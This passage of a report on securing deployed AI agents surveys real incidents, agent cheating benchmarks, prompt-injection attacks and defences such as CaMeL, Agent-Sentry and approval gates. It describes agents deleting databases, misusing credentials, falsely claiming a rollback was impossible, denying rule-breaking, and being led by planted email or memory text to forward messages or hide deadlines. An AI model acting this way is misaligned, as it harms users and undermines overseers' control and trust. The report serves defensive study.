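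These three cases became famous because they were dramatic. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which 622 involve destructive actions and 49 involve the misuse of credentials. It rates about 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor, and 121 as severe. The reports are unverified and were sorted by a language model, and nobody knows how many runs were uneventful. They therefore can't show how often agents do damage, but they suggest that most of the misbehaviour people report is recoverable.

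### What an agent's confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's agent gave Lemkin a similar explanation, writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score the catastrophe out of 100, it answered 95.

The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, although Crane presented it as the agent's admission "on the record". A model that answers such a question generates new text from the conversation so far, which by then includes the deletion and an upset user asking for an explanation. It can use that conversation to report what it did, but it has no dependable way of finding out why, and it is very likely to apologize whatever the reason was. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar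 point and mentions research showing that agents can tell users what they want to hear.

Replit's agent was also wrong when it told Lemkin that the rollback was impossible, a claim he could check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models' reports about themselves more systematically in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Researchers gave models hacking exercises with set rules, used an automated monitor to find attempts to break the rules, and then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Crane's agent confessed at length and others deny everything, so an agent's own account is of little use to an investigator. Railway's record of the request and the token sent with it is far better evidence.

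### How much the choice of model matters

Permissions can't settle every case, because some tasks require an agent to delete things. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. It needed permission to delete files there, so much depended on its judgement about which ones to delete.

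The test is part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating means tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios repeatedly and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Faisal gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and puts xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

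The cheating rate can change a lot between versions of a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. These figures are rough because there were so few scenarios, and the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table is much too wide to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

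In its own tests, AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and it thinks that how a developer trains a model matters more. A buyer therefore can't assume that the most capable model is also the best behaved, which weakens Crane's defence that he had bought the flagship model.

A deployer who moved from the worst model in Gray Swan's test to the best would probably see far fewer bad actions, without changing anything else in the setup. The test's rates don't predict how often an agent will delete a database, since many of the cheats are harmless shortcuts and a company's own tasks will differ from the test. If the 0.8% rate did carry over, agents running 1,000 such tasks a month would cheat about eight times, and the damage each time would depend on what their credentials allowed.

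## Letting an agent read material that outsiders can write

The agents at PocketOS and Replit did their damage without anyone attacking them. But an agent that reads email, web pages, support tickets or other people's code can also be attacked through that material. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in what the agent reads, and can thereby use credentials they could not have obtained themselves. Deployers therefore have to decide which outside material an agent may read and what else it may do after reading it.

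### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When a web shop looks up a customer by name, a well-written program sends the database a fixed command with a gap for the name, and sends the name separately. The database parses the command without the name, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the database treats it as a name and doesn't run it.

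A language model receives instructions and outside material in the same list of messages. Markers show where each part begins and where it came from, but the model has to learn from training what those markers mean. Developers train models to give the user's request more weight than a web page, which makes a model more likely to treat the page as material to work on rather than as instructions. The right wording can still overcome this tendency.

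Training a model to ignore every instruction in what it reads wouldn't work, because users often want an agent to follow some of them. A user who asks a coding agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation guide, which a stranger wrote, and one who asks an agent to deal with the morning's email wants it to do some of what the emails ask. The agent has to judge which requests its user would agree to, and an attacker tries to write a request that the agent will misjudge as one of these.

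*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Cleaning the input and marking off outside text both help, but the survey rates neither as reliable yet. Its evidence comes from 2023 to 2025, and the best models have since become much harder to fool, though none is immune.

A planted instruction can also outlast the task in which the agent read it. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could put a made-up rule into an OpenClaw agent's memory, after which the agent kept refusing a harmless request in later sessions. A user would have little reason to connect the refusals with something the agent had read earlier.

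### The combination that makes it dangerous

Planted text can do serious harm when an agent reads material that outsiders can write, has access to something sensitive, and can take actions or send information out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. The user then asks the agent to summarise the inbox and, if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had told it to. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't have to pick a victim.

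If the agent could open only the attacker's email, it would have no internal messages to forward. If it could read everything but send nothing, the messages would stay inside the company. If it handled only mail from colleagues, the attacker would have to get into a colleague's account or persuade someone to pass the email on.

An agent that can't send anything could still give its user a false summary. Opening a web page passes information to whoever runs the site, so a deployer who removes the email tool but leaves the browser may do little to stop the agent from sending information out.

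Useful agents tend to meet all three conditions, as the dot that claims a refund on a television does.

### How often planted text works

The best public evidence comes from a competition that Gray Swan ran with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts, and at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

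In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary job, and the participant could insert text in a particular place to try to make it take a harmful action. In most scenarios, the participant also had to get the agent to hide what had happened in its final reply. In one, a user asks for any urgent email, and the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, so a person who checks only the agent's replies would not find out about the attack or the deadline.

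Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. That is reasonable given how much participants knew, but less so given their skill, because anyone could enter, every failed experiment counted as an attempt, and a small number of skilled people had an outsized effect on the results. An expert who concentrated on one agent would probably beat the average. Even the best model, Opus 4.5, looks weaker if we count scenarios instead of attempts. Participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

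Newer models have since replaced most of those 13, and Gray Swan has kept running the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan also built a benchmark of 1,804 planted texts from attacks in the 2026 rounds that worked on several models.

On that benchmark, Anthropic reports that attackers got through to Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, though Anthropic chose what to publish. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic left out models that the competitors had attacked directly, since models do worse against attacks written for them.

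Nobody had written those texts to beat Fable 5.1, which also limits what the 0.1% means. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which practises on the same scenarios it will later face and gets 200 attempts at each. The newest version of Shade succeeded in 57% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, and at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 91% of its attempts against Anthropic's Opus 5.

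So figures for the same model range from 0.1% to 57%, depending on the attacker. Anthropic considers the stronger Shade a stress test and not a realistic threat, because real attackers don't know the details of the system they target. That is often true for a company's private agent, but less so for a popular agent with standard settings, which an attacker can install and practise on.

Where the model is weakest also depends on the test. On the fixed benchmark, Fable 5.1 failed most often when it operated a computer through the screen and almost never on coding tasks. The pattern reversed with Shade, and an older version of that attacker succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts on screen tasks. One such table is therefore not enough to show that a kind of work is safe. Fable 5.1 is also no longer the latest version, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)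 announced its successor on November 9.

### Why a low rate can still mean a high risk

Suppose each planted text has a 0.5% chance of working, the rate for the most resistant model in the competition, and an agent reads 200 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that reads a public inbox could read 200 such messages without anybody noticing.

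Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for an agent that operated a computer through the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one had succeeded rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been practically 100%. Presumably the agent resisted everything the attacker tried in some situations and gave way quickly in others.

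An attack that has worked once is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker can therefore test texts privately on a copy of the agent and send the target only one that worked, which then has a high chance of succeeding on the first try.

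The risk to a deployment depends on how many people can put text in front of the agent and how much they stand to gain. An agent that reads invoices from ten known suppliers may never see a malicious one. If it also accepts invoices from any address, attackers can try as many times as they like.

### More resistant models, and filters

Switching to a more resistant model is the least disruptive defence because the deployer doesn't have to redesign anything. The deployer also doesn't seem to have to accept a less capable model. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found only a weak link that could easily be due to chance. How a developer trains a model seems to affect its resistance more than how capable the model is.

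The most capable model still isn't always the most resistant. The newest Shade succeeded in 19% of attempts against Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5 and 57% against Fable 5.1. Fable's rate was higher because of a different safeguard. To avoid helping hackers, Anthropic passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 received about 64% of the requests in this test, including every attack that succeeded. None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

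Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the others, because the screening may have removed the most dangerous ones. But a measure against one danger left many tasks with a model that was easier to fool. Anthropic says it is working on how the two interact.

Filters run outside the model and inspect text or actions. Anthropic's "probes" check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The probes cut the stronger Shade's success rate from 57% to 13% against Fable 5.1 and from 91% to 18% against Opus 5. But in 36 of the 40 scenarios, at least one of the 200 attempts on Fable 5.1 still succeeded.

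In browser tests, Anthropic combined the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both. The attacks' success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 2.6% to zero across 110 test environments. However, the attackers had prepared their texts against an older model and had no chance to adapt them to the filters.

Anthropic's results don't include how many legitimate tasks the filters interrupt, which a deployer would also want to know. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) reports both figures for one kind of filter, a language model that compares each proposed action with the user's request. Sequeira and Iqbal tested it on Agent-Sentry Bench, their collection of 5,380 recorded agent runs in areas such as banking, travel and shopping. With carefully tuned instructions, the filter let through 98.0% of the legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of the attacks.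 With basic instructions, the same model let through 82.0% and blocked 75.5%. A company that sets up such a filter quickly could easily get results closer to the second pair. Because the filter is also a language model, an attacker can try to persuade it to allow a harmful action.

### Taking away one part of the combination

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is based on the assumption that models will sometimes follow planted text. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in a session: it processes input that may be untrustworthy, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a job needs all three, the agent shouldn't do it without supervision, such as a person's approval.

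Unlike a filter, the rule still protects a company when the model is completely fooled. A research agent that has no private data and only reads the open web and writes reports loses nothing by following the rule. An agent that drafts answers to customers from their records can keep working if it has no way to send the drafts.

Under the Rule of Two, an agent can do almost none of the work in some other jobs without a person. AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks, includes requests such as reading a file and paying the bill in it. The agent has to read a document that an outsider may have written, use a bank account, and move money. According to Sequeira and Iqbal, every request in AgentDojo and its newer companion AgentDyn relies on an untrusted source for sensitive details. An agent that followed the rule could finish few, if any, of these tasks without a person. The tests exaggerate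 the problem somewhat, since many real users would type in the account number themselves. But the agent would still be reading an outside file and making a payment, so the rule would apply.

A company can try to split such a job between two agents, one that reads messages from the public but has no access to customer records, and another that has the records but takes requests only from staff. The split fails if the second agent reads notes that the first one wrote, because those notes can contain an outsider's text. Memory causes a similar problem within a single agent. If an agent saves text from a web page on Monday and opens the payroll system on Tuesday, each session has only two of the properties, but the page's text is present in both. For the rule to hold, the deployer has to treat anything an agent saved while reading outside material as outside material too.

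An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, and how much depends largely on what its deployer counts as sensitive. For example, an agent that has no private data but can publish on a company's website could publish something the company would regret, unless the deployer treats the website as a sensitive system.

### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

Some designs let an agent have all three properties but prevent outside text from controlling what it does. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models. A planner sees the user's request but no outside material, and writes out the steps. A second, quarantined model reads the outside material but can't use any tools. It can only fill in details that the plan calls for.

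When a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the planner writes a plan to open the file, find the amount and the account number, and make the payment. Text in the file can't make the agent forward any email, because the plan has no step for that. The text could still supply a false account number, so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks whether a tool may use it. That check can also block a legitimate payment, because the account number on a real bill comes from the file too.

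A bigger drawback is that the planner has to choose the steps before the agent has read any of the material. This works for paying a bill, but not for resolving a customer's complaint, where the right steps depend on what the complaint says. CaMeL's developers reported that an agent using it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it. Sequeira and Iqbal cite a result of zero on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended.

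Progent, another system they tested, checks every action against a list of permitted tools and values. The list doesn't work well when the same value is right for one task and wrong for another. In one set of office tasks, some users want to email Lily White. In other tasks, the user only wants to delete a calendar entry, but an attacker has planted text to make the agent email her. If her address is on the list, the attack succeeds, and if it isn't, the legitimate emails fail.

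Sequeira and Iqbal's own system, Agent-Sentry, checks both a value and its source. It learns from records of earlier runs. When the agent proposes an action, a classifier compares the pattern of steps and sources with those records, then allows the action, blocks it or marks it as unclear. For unclear cases, Agent-Sentry checks whether it has seen the sensitive values before and whether they came from a trusted source. If that doesn't settle it, a language model compares the action with the user's request. Lily White's address would reach this last check if it came from something the agent had read. The language model would then block the email because the user had asked only for a deleted calendar entry.

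The table gives Sequeira and Iqbal's results on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. They used recordings in which the unprotected agent had either finished its task or fallen for an attack, so the figures without a defence are necessarily 100% for tasks completed and zero for attacks stopped. CaMeL can't work from recordings, so they ran it separately.

| Defence | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Seconds per run |
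|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | – |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.6 |
| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% | 4.3 |
| Agent-Sentry with rules, tested on the runs it had learned from | 95.1% | 94.3% | 5.5 |
| Agent-Sentry with rules, tested on new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.5 |
| Agent-Sentry with a trained classifier, tested on new runs | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.3 |

CaMeL's 31% is far below its developers' 77%, and much of the difference probably comes from AgentDyn. The figures for Agent-Sentry are averages across seven areas of work, three of them from AgentDyn. If CaMeL's figure is also an average across those seven, and it completed no tasks in the three AgentDyn areas, it averaged about 54% in the four AgentDojo areas. That is still a heavy loss, but a company with predictable tasks would lose less than the table suggests.

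Sequeira and Iqbal stress the 95.1% for Agent-Sentry. They argue that the comparison is fair because people also write the rules for CaMeL and Progent with all the tasks in view. The lower rows are a better guide to how Agent-Sentry would handle a company's future work. When the system had learned only from Agent-Sentry Bench, it allowed 64% to 79% of the legitimate AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs. More data would probably help, since those two sets supplied only 126 legitimate runs. On Agent-Sentry Bench, where it had thousands to learn from, the version with the trained classifier allowed 96.4% of new runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. Progent allowed only 69.2% there.

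None of these attacks was tailored to Agent-Sentry, and Shade's results show how much that can matter. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the final check won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one but carries the attacker's account number. Agent-Sentry also relies partly on the agent's own report of where each value came from, which it can only partly verify. It checks only actions, so a misleading summary or a bad link in a reply would get past it.

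CaMeL should hold up better against an attacker who adapts, because the planner never sees the attacker's text. That protection may be worth 20 extra seconds and many refused tasks for an agent that makes large payments in a few predictable ways. If the agent only tidies calendars, the delays and refusals would probably lead people to switch CaMeL off soon.

### Insecure by design, or fixable with old techniques

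Pirch and colleagues argue that some of what agents do remains insecure by design, but also that well-established techniques from operating systems can fix many of the flaws. These claims seem to conflict. If the first matters more, companies should keep agents away from outside material, but if the second does, they mostly need better engineering.

The four agents tested had quite different aims. Besides OpenClaw, they were IronClaw, which puts security first, Nanobot, which keeps its code small, and NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a restricted environment. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four agents, the code that controls access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. Operating systems have long separated such functions so that an attacker who breaks one doesn't automatically control the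 other. Using a language model doesn't prevent an agent's developers from doing the same.

The shared list of messages is a harder problem. An operating system gives each program its own memory, but when an agent resolves a complaint, the same model has to read both the complaint and the agent's instructions. CaMeL shows that a developer can separate the two, and AgentDyn shows which tasks then stop working. If the right action depends on what a stranger has written, the stranger has some influence over that action however the software is arranged.

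The two claims are therefore about different things. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a computer's user. Operating systems limit what a user's account can do after the user believes a fraudulent email, but they have never stopped the user from believing it. The old techniques of narrow credentials and isolation can limit an agent in the same way, and they may well fix most of the flaws in today's agents. But they won't make it safe to let an agent act freely on whatever arrives in a public inbox.

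### The hijacked tool at Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

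People disagree about how much the tool mattered. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On that account the theft looks largely like a conventional intrusion, but it may still have depended on the tool.

If the thieves could have used an employee's account to get into the systems the tool could reach, Binance would probably have lost the money even without the tool. But if the tool could do things that no account they controlled could, it was a confused deputy, and narrower access might have stopped them.

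"Hijacking" is also ambiguous. Planted text may have steered the tool, or intruders already inside may have given it orders. A filter for planted text would have helped only in the first case, while a limit on what the tool could reach would have helped in both.

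## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Limiting an agent's access can't remove all the risk, because some jobs require the agent to move money or delete files. A deployer can require a person's approval before such actions, but each pause uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

The deployer can have a person approve every action or only the consequential ones, let a second AI model decide, or let the agent act and have someone review the work afterwards. A single deployment can use all four approaches for different actions.

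### What 400 approvals a day would cost

If a hypothetical agent takes 400 actions a day and a person needs 20 seconds to approve each one, approving them all takes about 2.2 hours. If the company requires approval for only the 20 riskiest actions and the reviewer spends two minutes on each, the daily total falls to 40 minutes, and each risky action gets six times as much attention.

The other 380 actions now run without review. Suppose one of them updates a customer mailing list. The company classed this action as routine because it only edits a record, but saving the list also emails an announcement to everyone on it. If the agent loads the wrong 40,000 people, the reviewer's two minutes of care can't help, because the request never reaches the reviewer. Only a control other than the approval gate can limit the damage, such as a cap on the number of recipients or a delay before emails are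 sent.

Requiring approval for every action might not have caught the mistake either. The reviewer would have had 20 seconds to check a request to update a list, among 400 others. Suppose a reviewer catches 15% of harmful actions at that pace and 90% when taking two minutes. Reviewing only selected actions, at the slower pace, then catches more harmful actions overall if the selection includes more than one in six of them, since 0.15 ÷ 0.90 is one sixth. Most companies could probably select better than that. But a selection error lets the same kind of action through every time until somebody notices, whereas a tired reviewer misses harmful actions more or less at random.

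### Sorting actions by cost and reversibility

An action needs more scrutiny if a mistake would do serious damage, and even more if the mistake couldn't be undone. The table shows one way to combine these two factors.

| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs little | Editing a draft: let it run and review it later | Sending a colleague a reminder: let it run, with a cap on the number |
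| A mistake costs a lot | Changing a shop's prices: use an automated check or a delay | Paying a new supplier: require a person's approval and enforce a spending limit |

OpenAI advises companies to treat production changes, movements of sensitive data and significant financial or external actions as consequential. For each kind of action, they should define an enforced limit, the approval required and a way to recover.

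Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts actions similarly in its automatic mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project, because version control lets the user reverse the edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to an automated reviewer.

Few actions may need the strictest treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by its customers' agents and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, the agent with 400 actions a day would take about three that nobody could undo. However, a model made these classifications with a limited view of each deployment, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. An agent that writes to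 customers all day would have a far higher share of irreversible actions.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits reversible actions, but it can't get back a secret that has already left the company. This kind of review is already common. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 52.3% of the practitioners surveyed check results once the agent has finished. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that shows a coding agent the effects of each command and lets the agent undo them. On a set of 682 risky tasks, harm occurred in 21.2% of runs, about the same as the 19.7% with no approval, partly because the agent couldn't get back a credential it had sent.

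A decision about which actions need approval can also become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a support agent that can still use sensitive account functions after an attacker has compromised one of its components, because the system checks permissions only at start-up. Checking permissions at each request would prevent this but add a short delay.

### What a reviewer needs to see

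A reviewer who sees only "use the email tool?" has almost no information to base a decision on. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource it touches and the destination. The email request might then read "send 212 customer records to an address outside the company", which most people would think about before approving.

Coding agents often show the command instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what it would do to the user's files.

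Even an expert can't always tell what a command will do by reading it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command to clean up and rebuild a program. It removes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a separate file in each project defines what "clean" means. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox with no network connection and records what changes. A model then reads a short report of the changes and either keeps them or restores the earlier state.

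Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged a file, and on 102 matching tasks with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the report, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With the report, the model blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous ones. A typical decision took about three seconds with or without the report.

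A person who reads only the command has the same problem as the model. A company can't try out a payment or an email in a sandbox and then take it back, so the harness has to show the person the amount and the recipient before either is sent. A malicious tool might also behave well in the sandbox and do damage later, a case Wu and colleagues did not test.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do object when a decision seems worth considering, though many of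 those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and in each session replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so owners of a real system might check requests more carefully. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agent run for longer. The low stakes alone can't explain the decline during a session, because they were the same throughout. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

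Practitioners describe similar habits. Among the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking defeats the purpose if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, so many people already sort requests by risk to some extent.

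*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that each request uses up. In its model, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions, because extra requests weaken the reviewer's judgement on the ones that matter. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not from tests on people, but it is consistent with Anthropic's experiment.

Fatigue is not the only reason people approve actions they shouldn't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of those seven, even though 18 requests were unlikely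 to have tired them.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many would welcome. Letting it permanently delete an old work timesheet, as 12 did, is harder to defend. Participants may have been less careful because no real timesheet could be lost in a simulation, but they may also have judged actions by whether they seemed helpful instead of whether the job required them.

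### Ways to ask less often

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions still came back to them later. Their requests fell from 18 to about 11, but the total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably shorter. They also blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who were asked to approve every action. Yan doesn't establish why, but the participants may have relaxed because they had already set some rules.

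A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests without requiring the user to predict anything. The agent works freely inside it and asks only when it needs a file or network address outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut requests by 84% in the company's own use. At that rate, the invented agent's 400 requests would drop to 64, and approving them at 20 seconds each would take about 21 minutes. The reduction would be smaller for an agent that mostly contacts outside systems.

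People can also approve an agent's whole plan instead of each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as one alternative. The reviewer then has one decision to make and can see its context. But the agent can still depart from an approved plan, so the deployer still needs to require approval before any irreversible step.

Many experienced users stop approving actions and watch the agent instead. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Over roughly the same period of use, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that oversight means being able to step in when it matters.

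The Decoder was less impressed and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their most common reasons for interrupting support some doubt, since they did so to supply technical information or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). These users are clearly paying attention, but mostly to the progress of the work. Watching also can't prevent an action that takes seconds, such as the PocketOS deletion.

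### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic began making an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code in August 2026. By November 12, interactive sessions on every plan started with the reviewer on, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

A fast filter checks each action that needs review and lets most of them through. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about it before deciding. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. They don't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade them to make a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. If the slower check blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

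Such a reviewer can block a harmless action (a false alarm) or allow a harmful one (a miss). Making it stricter usually reduces misses but adds false alarms. In Anthropic's early tests, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Adding the slower check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

The 17% is based on just 52 real cases in which Claude Code went further than its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

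Later tests by Anthropic were more favourable. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in the experiment with paid testers. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose which type of approval to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

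An independent test in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had much worse results. It gave three coding agents deliberately ambiguous jobs, such as deleting old experiment files without being told whose. The automated reviewers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. The reviewers also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. Using stronger models did not reliably help.

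The two sets of results are compatible, because Anthropic's testers saw plainly dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues' agents proposed ordinary commands aimed at the wrong targets. For example, a command that deletes a colleague's files looks just like one that deletes your own. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule they broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating which files, owners and environments the job covered, the reviewers missed 8% to 26% of those same actions, and false alarms fell to 3% or less.

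A sentence stating the limits of a job takes a user a few seconds to write, and it helps the agent as well as the reviewer. When the agents repeated all 128 jobs with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. But those limits came from the benchmark's answer key and were complete, whereas real users will forget some.

### Why misses matter more when the stakes rise

A false alarm causes about the same disruption whatever the agent is doing, while the harm from a missed action depends on what the action damages. If the hypothetical agent tries something harmful once a month, and Anthropic's early error rates apply to all 400 of its daily actions, a reviewer using both stages would raise 1.6 false alarms a day and miss about two harmful actions a year. With only the strict first stage, it would raise 34 false alarms a day and miss about 0.8 harmful actions a year.

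The stricter setting therefore prevents about 1.25 harmful actions a year but causes nearly 12,000 extra false alarms. If each false alarm wastes a minute, that comes to about 200 hours. If the agent's mistakes cost $500 each to repair, the company would save roughly $600 for those hours of work. If they cost $500,000 each, it would save over $600,000, which would justify the time.

For the most harmful actions, even a few misses by a reviewing model are too many. OpenAI says such a model should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. Anthropic says its reviewer is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and advises people to check changes to that infrastructure themselves. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company also argues for fixed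 limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment instead of relying only on approvals or the model's own safeguards.

### Whether a person in the loop adds protection

The main argument for requiring a person's approval is that the person often has information the software lacks. In the file-deletion job, the user knows which files are theirs, even though they never wrote it down. A person also isn't vulnerable to quite the same tricks as a model, while a second model reviewing the first may share its weaknesses.

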